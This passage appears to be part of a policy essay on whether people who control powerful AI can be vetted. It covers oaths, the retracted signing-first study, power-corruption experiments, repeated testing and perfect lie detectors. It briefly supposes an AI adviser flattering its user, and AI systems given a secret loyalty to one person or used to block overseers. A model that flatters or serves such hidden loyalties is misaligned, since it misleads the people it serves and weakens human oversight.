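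Participants who scored low on a four-item questionnaire about sincerity and modesty cheated more, but the oaths were not reliably less effective on them. This result is mildly encouraging, though it is weak evidence about people with extreme malevolent traits, because the questionnaire was so short and dishonest people can fake their answers.

### The retracted study on signing first

A much smaller change once seemed to make people more honest. In a famous 2012 study, five researchers reported that people told the truth more often if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In theory, signing first made them think about ethics before they could cheat. Governments around the world tried to apply the idea.

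The evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and from 13,488 customer records at a car insurance company. Customers who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which looked like a sign of honesty.

All five researchers later joined two others to check the result, in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). In six new experiments with 5,794 people, they found no benefit from signing first. One of these repeated an original laboratory experiment, this time with 1,235 people. They also noticed in the insurance records that, before the experiment began, the cars in one group had been driven on average about 15,000 miles more than those in the other, although random assignment should have made the groups similar.

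After the team published the old insurance data, the research blog Data Colada concluded that the data were fabricated, as it recounts in *Clusterfake*. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, according to its *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*. Behavioral Scientist's *Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud* reports that Data Colada later alleged that somebody had also tampered with the data from one of the laboratory experiments.

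The study compared two places to sign, rather than signing with not signing, so this does not show that oaths are useless. Kristal and colleagues make the same point. But this is a good reason to be careful with impressive results in this field. Two researchers who worked on the 2012 paper also contributed to the test of 21 oaths. That team registered its plans in advance and published its data, so others can check the work.

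### The Dutch bankers' oath

Since January 2015, the Netherlands has required everyone who works in banking to swear or promise to act ethically, obey the rules, keep confidences and "make the customer's interests central". Employees sign the text at a ceremony, and an independent foundation can hold them personally accountable for breaking it, so the oath relies on public commitment and legal liability as well as conscience.

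Some evidence suggested that bankers needed an oath. Swissinfo's *Banking industry ‘promotes dishonest behaviour’* describes an experiment in which bankers could gain up to $200 by cheating. They cheated more if the researchers had first encouraged them to think about their jobs, but people in other industries did not cheat more after a similar reminder. Alain Cohn, one of the researchers, recommended a professional oath and ethics training.

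Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent trained actors to 201 branches of two large banks to see how sworn bankers behave. Each actor posed as a customer who wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car but had €12,000 in savings. A Dutch consumer institute advised such a customer to keep about €3,800 in reserve, which left enough to buy the car without a loan. The bank would earn more if the customer borrowed.

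In a third of the visits, the actor only asked for advice, and 46.3 percent of the advisers recommended the loan more strongly than using savings. That share was 29.9 percent in another third, where the actor first mentioned the bankers' oath and asked what it was for. It was 35.8 percent in the remaining visits, where the actor complained that their own bank cared more about profits and asked how this bank protected its customers.

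A reminder of the oath seems to have helped customers. Only the oath reminder produced a statistically reliable improvement, so Weitzel and Kirchler think mentioning the oath does more than mentioning customers' interests. But with 67 visits of each kind, the two reminders differed by only four advisers, which could easily be chance. An actor who knew about the oath may also have seemed like a customer who would complain.

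All of the advisers had taken the oath, so the study cannot show whether it had made them more honest. But nearly half of them favoured the bank's product when nobody mentioned the oath. In a survey beforehand, Dutch regulators and policy experts had expected a reminder to have a bigger effect than it did.

Tom Loonen and Mark Rutgers questioned 800 bankers and found that they knew little about the oath, had little trust in it and tended to oppose it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). The researchers doubted that the oath would promote integrity or restore confidence in banks. Employees who do not know what they swore can hardly use the oath as a common standard for refusing a manager's orders.

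The advisers did better when a customer reminded them of their promise. A chief executive's directors or staff could do the same by asking him, before an important decision, how it fits his oath. This would work only if they were willing to annoy him and he cared about the answer.

### Swearing to a constitution or to a man

The experiments tested promises to be honest. Officials who take an oath of office usually also promise loyalty to something, and what they promise loyalty to can matter more than whether they are sincere.

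The US Constitution requires legislators, judges and executive officials to swear or affirm that they will support it. Military officers promise to support and defend the Constitution against all enemies, foreign and domestic. Enlisted soldiers make the same promise, but also swear to obey the orders of the president and their officers, in accordance with military law. The officers' oath does not mention obeying the president, so an officer can refuse a plainly illegal order and still say he is keeping his oath.

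When the Civil War began in 1861, about 300 army officers who had sworn an oath to the United States left to serve the Confederacy, many of them convinced that they owed more to their home states. Afterwards, the Fourteenth Amendment barred from office anyone who had sworn to support the Constitution and then joined a rebellion. But even a constitutional penalty works only if someone is willing and able to apply it. Congress lifted the ban for most former Confederates in 1872, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not enforce the ban against candidates for federal office unless Congress let them.

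An oath can also become a test of political loyalty, much like the polygraph questions about criticism of the FBI's director. In 1949 the University of California began to require its staff to swear that they were not members of the Communist Party. The following year its governing board dismissed 31 academics who refused, though it did not accuse them of being Communists. Many objected to a political test for teaching, including the psychologist Edward Tolman, who led the resistance. The medieval historian Ernst Kantorowicz refused even though he had fought against Communists in Munich in 1919. A state court ordered the university to take the academics back in 1951, and California's highest court did the same in 1952.

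The California oath was worse than useless for screening. It caught almost no liars, because a secret Communist who was willing to lie could sign it and keep his job. Its false positives were people of unusual integrity, who lost their jobs because they took oaths seriously enough to refuse one they thought was wrong.

The German army's oath shows how an oath can protect a tyrant. Under the Weimar Republic, soldiers had sworn loyalty to the constitution. On August 2, 1934, the day President Hindenburg died, the army's leaders had their men swear "unconditional obedience" to Adolf Hitler by name.

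Some officers later gave their oath to Hitler as a reason for not resisting him. It is hard to know how many of them meant it, and some may have used the oath as an excuse for fear or agreement. Older officers had also sworn to uphold the republic's constitution, but that had not stopped them from serving Hitler, who destroyed the republic. Claus von Stauffenberg, who tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in July 1944, had taken the same oath to him.

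Even when officers used the oath only as an excuse, it made resistance harder. An officer thinking of joining a plot knew that all his colleagues had sworn to obey Hitler, and had to wonder how many would feel bound by it. The oath gave officers a common reason to obey, instead of the common standard that helps them refuse an illegal order. Some of the plotters believed they had to kill Hitler, and not just arrest him, partly because his death would release soldiers from their oath.

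A good oath should therefore name rules that stand above the leader, so that people can keep the oath by refusing an order. Forethought describes the danger that a head of state could make military robots put his orders above the law. This would be a more reliable version of the 1934 oath, because the robots could not turn against him as Stauffenberg turned against Hitler.

### Oaths for AI developers

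Several professions have considered copying medicine's Hippocratic oath. After the 2008 financial crisis, students at Harvard wrote an oath for business graduates, and the economist George DeMartino proposed one for economists in 2011, as Jacquemet and colleagues recount. In 2018 two Microsoft executives, Brad Smith and Harry Shum, raised the idea of an oath for people who build AI. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni then drafted one by adapting a modern version of the Hippocratic oath.

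Doctors, however, need a licence to practise, and a medical board can take it away. AI researchers need no licence, so one who broke a professional oath could keep working. Enforcement would depend on conscience, reputation and how colleagues responded.

Colleagues can act together against someone who breaks an oath only if they agree that it has been broken. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 shows why that could be difficult. Suppose everyone at the company had sworn to put the safety of humanity first. The oath would not have helped anyone choose a side, because the directors could have said they were keeping it by dismissing Sam Altman, and the employees who threatened to leave could have said they were keeping it by saving a company they believed in.

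A promise about particular acts would be more useful. Engineers could swear never to give an AI system a secret loyalty to any person, and to tell the whole board if anyone instructs them to. Executives could swear to show the directors every safety test result they ask for. An engineer who received such an instruction would know that obeying it would break the oath, and that everyone else on the team knew this too. The tax experiment gives this approach modest support, because the promise that named the exact behaviour did best.

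The oath should bind the staff as well as the chief executive, since the staff are the ones who might have to refuse orders. The oath would offer less protection as AI systems took over their work.

### Pledges by companies

AI companies have made public pledges more often than their leaders have taken oaths. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

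The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so only conscience and reputation can hold companies to it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The executives who signed may feel bound by conscience, but the next chief executive will not have signed anything. Reputation could have more effect, because everyone could see that a company had broken its word if it never appointed an auditor. An auditor with access to the company's internal workings would probably be more useful than the promise to appoint one.

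Public pledges can also change when keeping them becomes a disadvantage. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted a safety policy that committed it to pause developing more powerful AI if its safeguards were not good enough. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

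Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose influence over how the technology developed. The new policy instead relies on published safety plans and risk reports.

The argument may well be right, since a promise to stop can be a bad one if stopping only hands the lead to someone worse. But the revised policy removes the commitment when rivals are close behind, which is when a company would give up the most by pausing. Others who control powerful technology could use the same reasoning to excuse far worse things, since almost anyone who wants to keep power can point to a rival who would misuse it.

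The original pledge still did some good because it was specific. Journalists could compare the old policy with the new one and report exactly what Anthropic had removed. If the company had promised only to develop AI responsibly, it could have made the same decision without changing its pledge.

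## Does someone who passes stay trustworthy in power?

Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" in an argument about how to write history. Acton, an English Catholic historian, had harshly reviewed a history of the popes by Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman. Creighton, who edited the journal Acton was reviewing for, printed the review but objected in private, as First Things' *Power and corruption* recounts, and Acton replied in April 1887.

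Acton's letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* is largely about the burden of proof. Creighton wanted historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton thought any presumption should be against people in power and grow with their power, because historians had to hold them responsible if the law could not. He complained that people would hang a nobody for murder but excuse Queen Elizabeth, who was said to have asked a jailer to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. He added that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, and that authority makes them worse. So he believed both that bad people become powerful and that power corrupts them.

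Lord Acton argued that suspicion of the powerful should increase with their power. Vetting tends to have the opposite effect, because a candidate who passes gains both power and trust. By Acton's rule, a board should watch its chief executive more closely as the company's AI becomes more powerful, however well the executive did on any test.

A candidate can also change after passing honestly, even if every test was accurate when she took it. Suppose she has always been honest, scores well on every measure of character and means her oath. Fifteen years later she controls an AI system that could overrule a parliament, and she refuses to give it up because she no longer trusts anyone else with it.

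### Leaders who gave up power

George Washington is the usual counterexample to Acton. In 1783 he commanded a victorious army that Congress had failed to pay. Some of his officers were considering using it to pressure Congress. Washington talked them out of it and resigned his command that December. He later served two terms as president and left office in 1797, although the Constitution did not yet limit the number of terms.

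Acton wrote only that power *tends* to corrupt, so one such leader does not refute him. Washington's political power was also far from absolute, since he depended on unpaid soldiers and thirteen states with their own militias. He came much closer to absolute power at his plantation, Mount Vernon, where he held hundreds of people in slavery. He kept that power until he died, though his will provided for freeing the people he owned. When Ona Judge escaped from his household in 1796, he tried more than once to get her back. Asking whether Washington would give up an army would have revealed little about how he treated people who could not resist him.

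Giving up power does not prove good character. The Roman general Sulla became dictator with no time limit, published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and then resigned.

Althaus and Baumann name several leaders who rose within autocratic systems and governed fairly well, including the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius and King Juan Carlos I of Spain. Juan Carlos inherited sweeping powers from the dictator Francisco Franco in 1975 and helped turn Spain into a democracy. In 2020 he left the country during investigations into his finances, which prosecutors later closed without charging him. Marcus Aurelius left the empire to his son Commodus, who ruled so badly that members of his household had him killed. A trustworthy controller also has to choose a trustworthy successor, or let someone else choose one.

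More ordinary leaders often give up power. Of the presidents since 2000 who reached the end of their permitted time in office, at least a third tried to stay longer and up to two-thirds did not. But courts, rival parties or armies might have stopped many of the latter if they had tried, and we cannot tell how many would have left without that pressure.

### Change, revelation and attraction

There are three common explanations for why powerful people behave badly, and each has different consequences for screening.

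Power may change people, in which case even a perfect test result goes out of date. In the example of the ten candidates, someone who passed had a 6 percent chance of being untrustworthy, compared with 20 percent for someone untested. Suppose that power then corrupts 3 percent of the remaining trustworthy controllers each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. After ten years, the chance would be about 31 percent for a controller who had passed and 41 percent for an untested one. The test would still help, but ten years in power would raise the risk by more than passing the test had lowered it.

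Power may reveal what people were already like rather than change them. Someone who was always willing to exploit others may have behaved well only because a boss or the police could punish them. A good enough test could detect this willingness before they gained power. Without such a test, the best evidence is probably how candidates treated people who depended on them, such as junior staff, when nobody who could punish them was watching.

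Positions of power may also attract untrustworthy people. If so, screening is more useful than in a random group, because more of the people who fail really are untrustworthy. An organisation could also try to change who applies, for example by making the job less lucrative or by approaching people who had not sought it.

Robert Mugabe's career could fit all three explanations. When he became prime minister of Zimbabwe in 1980, he promised reconciliation, and many foreign governments admired him. Within three years, a special army brigade under his government was killing civilians in Matabeleland, a region where his main rival had strong support. Power might have changed him. But within months of taking office he had agreed to let North Korea train the brigade, which suggests he was already prepared to use force against opponents. He had also fought for years to get power. To separate the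 explanations, researchers need to assign power themselves, ideally at random.

### Leaders in money games

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran experiments with business students in Switzerland for *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In the first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of 478 students as leaders. Each leader decided once how to split real money with followers, who sat in the same room but had no say and did not know who their leader was.

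By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders had three followers, who shared the 60-point loss. Some could also take an extra 150 points, which made the followers lose 180 in total.

About 39 percent of leaders with one follower and no extra option enriched themselves at the group's expense. About 60 percent of those with either more followers or the extra option did so, as did 78 percent of those with both.

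A second experiment followed 168 leaders through three stages of five decisions each. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. Every leader then started with one follower. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and in the third they also got the 150-point option. The researchers estimated how likely leaders were to be selfish in all five decisions of a stage, or in none:

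| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More power: always selfish | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| More power: never selfish | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| Same power: always selfish | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| Same power: never selfish | 50% | 51% | 49% |

The rise between the first two stages could be due to chance, but the rise in the third stage is much too large for that. Most of the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not take the selfish option. Among these leaders, 47 percent of those whose power stayed the same kept to their own standard throughout the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power.

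The students had filled in a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier. Those who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish decisions at the start, so choosing honest leaders would help. But Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of gaining power. With only 72 leaders gaining power, the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect.

Power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as much as those with low testosterone. A saliva test is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but this is one result from a fairly small group. The men also averaged more than five times as much testosterone as the women, so a company that screened for it would mostly reject men.

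### Did the leaders change?

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. A leader weighs the money against the discomfort of breaking a social norm:

Leader's benefit = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is the money the leader starts with, *x* is the amount the leader takes, *l* is the gain from each unit taken, and *n* is the most that other people consider acceptable to take. Each unit beyond *n* causes the leader discomfort *c*, which the researchers assume shrinks as the leader's power *p* grows. The leader breaks the norm when *l* is larger than *c*(*p*). In this model, power changes people by weakening their conscience.

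But the leaders could have behaved the same way without changing. Suppose a leader will act selfishly only for 100 points or more. He turns down 50 points in the first stage and takes 150 in the third, so he looks corrupted although only the offer has changed. Having more followers may also have made selfishness easier to excuse, because each of three followers lost 20 points, whereas a single follower lost 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem.

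*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) offers more direct evidence of change. It reports a similar experiment that also measured how leaders reasoned about moral questions, and leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way. Having more ways to divide the money also enabled leaders to act selfishly, but that seems more like an effect of opportunity than a change of character.

Someone who passes a screening test may later betray that trust because their conscience has changed, or because they were always willing to do so for a large enough reward. The two cause much the same difficulty for a company choosing who will control its technology, since a test that offers small temptations would miss both.

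### Moral identity

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, supports the view that power reveals what people are already like. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity, meaning that being a moral person mattered less to their idea of who they were, acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong moral identity acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make the second group more aware of the moral side of a decision and the first group less aware.

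If this is right, the same promotion could make one person worse and another better, and the company could use a good test to choose whom to promote. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, similarly describes power as something that can profoundly change people but also frees them to express themselves, so the outcome may depend on what they are like.

The Swiss experiment makes this less convincing. Partly because of the work on moral identity, Bendahan and colleagues had expected honest leaders to resist the effects of power, but their results did not show this. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so both results could be correct. But the research on moral identity looked at people's sense of being powerful, while the Swiss leaders had actual power (over other people's money), as a controller will.

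### Findings that did not hold up

In many experiments on power, researchers asked participants to imagine having power, or to remember a time when they had it, instead of giving them any. The researchers then measured how the participants behaved. Bendahan and colleagues warn that people in such experiments may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly.

Other researchers have repeated the experiments behind several well-known findings and not got the same results. In 2010 a study of 42 people reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" raised testosterone and made people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried this with 200 people in 2015. Their participants said they felt more powerful, but did not show the changes in hormones and risk-taking that the earlier study had reported. Dana Carney, who led the original study, later said she no longer believed the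 effect was real.

Another well-known finding, from 2006, was that people who feel powerful become worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. The Many Labs 3 project repeated one of the original experiments at about 20 universities and did not find the effect.

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is probably the most famous evidence that power makes ordinary people cruel. Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and stopped the experiment after six days because the guards had become abusive. Recordings later showed that his team had urged guards to be tough. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar experiment for the BBC in 2001, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

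These failures mostly affect research on imagined power, poses and role-play. They do not undermine the money games, where leaders could take real money from other people. But the effect of testosterone in particular still needs independent confirmation.

### Who wants the job?

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) studied whether dishonest people are drawn to government jobs by testing 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India. Each student privately rolled a die 42 times and reported the results, earning more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but someone who reported mostly fives and sixes had almost certainly cheated. About a third of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach less than 1 percent of the time.

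The students who reported totals above the median were about 6 percentage points more likely to want a government job than those below it. The difference is modest and the evidence for it is fairly weak, though a more detailed analysis of the totals gave a stronger result.

The researchers also gave the task to 165 government nurses, paying them in sweets. Inspectors had been making surprise visits to the nurses' clinics for two years. Nurses who reported above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when they should have been working. Answers to direct questions about bribery and success did not predict absence.

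A trivial game predicted real misconduct better than asking people about their attitudes. The game probably worked because the nurses did not know its purpose. Candidates to control an AI system would soon learn it, and could pass by reporting ordinary numbers.

Nurses who had worked for the government longer also reported higher totals. The job may have made them less honest, or honest nurses may have been more likely to leave.

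The pattern was the opposite in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, had 862 students of law, economics and political science play 40 rounds of a guessing game. In each round a student silently guessed a number, saw a die roll on the screen, and then reported the guess, earning about 33 cents if it was right. An honest student would guess correctly about one time in six. If *Y* is the number of correct guesses a student reports, then:

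Estimated cheating rate = 6/5 × (*Y*/40 − 1/6)

Someone who claimed 20 correct guesses probably cheated in about 40 percent of the rounds. Between 14 and 17 percent of the students hardly cheated, while roughly a fifth cheated almost every time.

Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated in 36 percent of rounds, compared with 46 percent for the others. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector* also found that, among prospective Danish public employees, dishonesty in a dice game was strongly associated with lower motivation to serve the public.

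Money seems to explain part of the Danish result. The less honest students cared more about pay, and private employers paid better. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at different salaries, higher public-sector pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. Hanna and Wang suggest that government jobs in India may attract dishonest people because those jobs offer more opportunities for corruption.

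These studies suggest that dishonest people choose jobs where dishonesty or ambition pays best, and that powerful jobs attract them only in some places. This is not reassuring about advanced AI, because controlling it could bring great wealth as well as power. But the students were choosing their first jobs, and few were competing for leadership roles. The studies also didn't examine people who want power to carry out a grand plan, and who might never cheat for 33 cents.

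### Power beyond the evidence

The leaders in the second Swiss experiment could gain about one dollar from an ordinary selfish decision and three from the most selfish one. Someone controlling a decisive AI system might be able to reshape a country. We do not know how people's behaviour changes when the stakes rise that much. Larger stakes might make some people more careful, because they can no longer tell themselves that nobody will be seriously hurt. Others may behave well until someone offers them something they want.

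In one way, the leaders in the experiment were closer to absolute power than people in most real jobs, because nobody could catch, punish or replace them. Even so, about 22 percent of those with the most power made no selfish decisions in the last stage. But the leaders went back to being students afterwards, so they had no chance to make their power permanent and no reason to fear giving it up. A ruler who has already harmed people may hold on to power mainly to avoid prison.

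Historical rulers are a better comparison in terms of what is at stake, but even a dictator depended on generals and officials, whom AI systems might replace. A leader who seemed fair might have listened to colleagues and kept promises partly because they needed those colleagues' help. We would then learn how much of that fairness came from conscience only after the leader no longer needed them.

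Flattery makes this worse. Advisers who hope for promotion have a reason to praise a controller's decisions, and those who object may lose access. An AI adviser trained to please its user could offer praise at any hour. The controller might come to believe that opponents are stupid or dangerous and that giving up power would be irresponsible. No single decision has to feel like corruption. The candidate who refused to give up her system after fifteen years could sincerely say that she had kept her promise to protect the public.

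### Testing controllers again

Testing people more than once partly addresses the problem that they can change, because a later test could detect an intention that the controller formed after the first one. The US Energy Department's five-yearly reviews and the continuing checks on clearance holders already work this way.

Examiners can also ask better questions in later tests. Before the appointment, they can only ask how the candidate would use power. A year afterwards, they can ask whether the controller has hidden a safety result from the board or told an engineer to give an AI system a secret loyalty. Investigators can check the answers because they concern past events. They can also look for gradual changes, such as fewer people willing to disagree with the controller each year.

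The tests would need to be much more accurate than the polygraph. Suppose a controller takes one every year at the "suspicious" setting used earlier, which wrongly fails 16 percent of honest people. If the results are independent, about 83 percent of controllers who stay honest for ten years will fail at least once. At the "friendly" setting, about 4 percent will. But each test at that setting catches only one in five untrustworthy people, so catching a controller who turned bad would take five tests on average. Someone who reacts the same way every time might never fail.

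An annual test leaves a controller up to a year to form a plan and carry it out. That delay may be tolerable for an official who takes bribes, because the harm builds up slowly and a court can punish it later. But a controller who could seize permanent power in a week would need to be checked almost continuously, which would be closer to supervision than to testing.

Repeated tests also give the controller practice at taking them and a growing reason to influence the examiners, so the examiners would have to stay independent for as long as the controller holds the job. Colleagues would need to be able to report changes in the controller's behavior without losing their own jobs, and a failed test would have to lead quickly to an investigation and, if necessary, loss of access.

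Above all, the controller must be unable to cancel the next test. An agreement signed before the appointment could make his access to the system expire unless an outside body renewed it, so that refusing a test would have the same effect as failing it. That would work only while the outside body could shut him out. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but could not keep him out. If the controller's AI could defeat anyone who tried to cut off his access, he could stop taking the tests whenever he liked.

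## Would a perfect lie detector solve the problem?

James Halperin's novel *The Truth Machine* (1996) is about a lie detector that is never wrong. In the story, a new American law gives violent criminals with a previous conviction one trial, one quick appeal and then immediate execution. Preventing abuse of the law requires a machine that detects every lie, and Pete Armstrong, a former child prodigy, builds one. Soon everyone must pass a test to get a job or a licence, and trying to override the machine carries the death penalty. Violent crime falls sharply, politicians become honest and the world unites under one government.

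The Dallas Observer's *Nothing But The Truth* complained that Halperin never seriously considers how a world with a perfect lie detector could become a nightmare. But the plot does include one serious danger. Armstrong secretly builds a backdoor into the machine that lets him lie undetected by silently reciting lines from a Walt Whitman poem.

Real lie detectors are far from perfect, but imagining a perfect one helps to separate the problems that better technology could fix from those it could not. A perfect lie detector would always show whether people believe what they say, but not whether their beliefs are true.

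### The debate on the Extropians list

In the late 1990s, members of the Extropians, a mailing list for technology enthusiasts who prized individual liberty, argued about whether a perfect lie detector would be good for the world. In September 1999 one of them, Enigl, asked whether people should develop it before nanotechnology or alongside it. The group expected nanotechnology to let people build almost anything from individual molecules, including terrible weapons. Enigl wanted to avoid disaster without giving up freedom and privacy.

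Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about advanced AI, replied that truth machines were probably as much of a threat as nanotechnology. He thought they would strengthen every government's hold over its citizens. They might also help citizens control the government, but only in Western democracies, and only if citizens could interrogate politicians. He thought Congress would almost certainly outlaw all use outside government, "even voluntary private use", because its members knew they would lose their jobs. He guessed that 95 percent of members of Congress, senior officials and corporate executives would have to be removed if citizens managed to use the machines against self-serving leaders. He expected those leaders to band together and use the machines to enforce a dictatorship instead.

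Yudkowsky had been less gloomy nine months earlier. He already thought politicians would unite to stay in power, but he expected democracies to win in the end. He also hoped voters would get to choose between honest candidates, and that debate would improve once everyone had to accept that their opponents meant well.

The 95 percent is only a guess, but history gives his prediction some support. The Wilson Quarterly's *Truth Be Told* reports that when the polygraph appeared in the 1920s and 1930s, American police and politicians quickly rejected it because they realised others could use it against them. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act also restricts private employers but exempts the government. However, that law protects workers and does not stop a politician from volunteering for a test. A ban on volunteering would go much further, and voters might well ask what its supporters had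 to hide.

Another member, Billy Brown, argued that the machine would help dictators more than democracies. A dictator who knew exactly who was plotting against him could arrest the plotters and give everyone else enough freedom to run a healthy economy. At present, Brown wrote, dictators dare not allow even a little freedom because it makes a revolution easier.

Yudkowsky replied that a dictator who shot everyone who thought about rebelling would have nobody left to do the work. If he shot only those who had begun to plan, a spontaneous uprising would eventually overthrow him. He made an exception for nanotechnology, which could make a dictator stronger than the rest of the population combined. Obedient AI workers and soldiers could do the same, so in a world with very advanced AI, his reply would give little reason to expect the dictator to fall.

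### What honest leaders could gain

Sam Harris made the case for lie detection in an essay for the website Edge. He argued that deception may hinder cooperation even more than violence does, because frauds, murders, terrorist attacks and genocides all depend on lies. He imagined "zones of obligatory candor", such as courtrooms and boardrooms, where everyone would expect a detector to be running. He thought people would find this no stranger than having to keep their clothes on in a restaurant. In his view, the detectors would not have to run all the time, because people would rarely risk an important lie if they knew somebody could check it.

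Well-intentioned people who control powerful technology currently can't prove their intentions, because dishonest people can say the same things. When Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman asked Sam Altman in 2017 whether AGI was really his main motivation, a perfect lie detector would have shown them whether he believed his answer.

Proof of good intentions could also prevent a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the possibility that other countries might attack first if they feared that the United States would use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. Suppose a rival government will attack if it thinks the chance of being destroyed is above 20 percent, and it currently puts the chance at 30 percent. Of this, 20 points are the chance that the American president already intends to do it, and 10 points are the chance that the president does not but will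 later change their mind or be replaced by a more aggressive successor.

If the president denies any such intention and passes a perfect test, the rival can rule out the first possibility. The chance falls to 12.5 percent (10 of the remaining 80), so the rival does not attack. The test has prevented a war without revealing anything about future presidents. Patell and Guest call a change in a country's leaders or their aims a "type shift". They also point out that reassurance may not have to last forever, because rivals may expect to catch up. But the test could also start the war if the president failed or refused to take it.

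Lukas Finnveden discusses the same kind of promise in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). Accurate lie detection would make it easier to cooperate, because people could decide to keep a commitment and then prove that they meant it. For instance, countries might agree that nobody would start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, without the consent of most other nations. Each leader could then show the others that they intended to comply.

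A perfect lie detector would also let leaders prove that they meant their threats. A leader who passed a test while promising to go to war over a small island would be much harder to ignore. Finnveden notes that the advice from traditional game theory is mostly to commit to something crazy before your opponent does. If two leaders both followed that advice, they could end up in a war that neither wanted. He suggests considering a norm against doing something specifically because someone else doesn't want it, which would rule out many threats. He also lists highly powerful lie detection among the "scary technologies" that might arrive too fast for governments to handle.

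Inspectors could use a perfect lie detector to check agreements that are hard to verify in other ways. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes workable ways to check international agreements about AI, but predicts that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. With the detector, inspectors could ask a defence minister whether the country had any undeclared AI weapons, without entering its bases. They would also have to ask officers and engineers, because a government could hide the weapons from its own minister.

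A perfect lie detector would make conspiracies much riskier, especially large ones. If examiners tested a randomly chosen fifth of an organisation's staff each year, a plot with ten members would have only about an 11 percent chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of avoiding any tests that year. Someone acting alone would have an 80 percent chance. Since AI could let one person do what used to take a large conspiracy, examiners would have to test everyone who had enough access to act alone.

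### "Do you intend to seize power?"

Suppose an examiner asks the head of an AI company this question. He says no, and the perfect detector shows that he believes his answer.

He might understand "seize" differently. Perhaps he plans to make the government so dependent on his AI that it cannot refuse him anything, and considers this good business. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lie Detectors* notes that quick-witted characters sometimes beat the machine with answers that are literally true but misleading.

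The examiner could ask a question that is much harder to evade, such as "Do you have any plan that your directors would try to stop if they knew about it?" But an honest executive planning a merger that some directors would hate might also have to say yes. The examiner would then have to ask about the plan.

With enough questions, an examiner could extract any secret. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so ten answers can pick out one of 1,024 hiding places. A head of state therefore has a good reason to refuse unlimited questioning, which could reveal where the country's submarines are. The two sides could agree on a list of questions beforehand, but this would give a dishonest leader time to find true answers that conceal his plans.

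The executive might also have no plan yet, or might avoid making one until after the test. For example, he could tell an AI system to prepare for every possible emergency, suspect that its work would include a way to take over the government, and leave the files unopened. He could then truthfully say that he had no intention of seizing power and had never seen a plan to do so.

A person might also be wrong about himself. In an exchange on the Extropians list (Yudkowsky 1998), the economist Robin Hanson agreed that brain scans could probably detect deliberate lies, but he worried more about the lies people tell themselves. His example was politicians who sincerely believe that public schools are best for everyone but send their own children to private ones. Another member, John Clark, added that the most dangerous monsters are sincere, and said he thought Hitler really believed he was doing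 good.

These problems would make a perfect detector much less useful than one might expect. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 candidates for control of an AI system are untrustworthy. If, as before, half of those 200 sincerely deny wanting to abuse power, the detector fails only the 100 liars. Of the 900 people who pass, 100 are untrustworthy, or about 11 percent. With the polygraph at the "suspicious" setting, the figure would be about 13 percent.

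For a group of ten candidates, the chance that at least one untrustworthy person passes would be about 65 percent with the perfect detector and 67 percent with the polygraph. The difference is small because the polygraph accidentally flags some untrustworthy candidates who answer sincerely. The main benefit of the perfect detector in this example is that it never fails a trustworthy candidate. If all the untrustworthy candidates were lying, it would catch every one.

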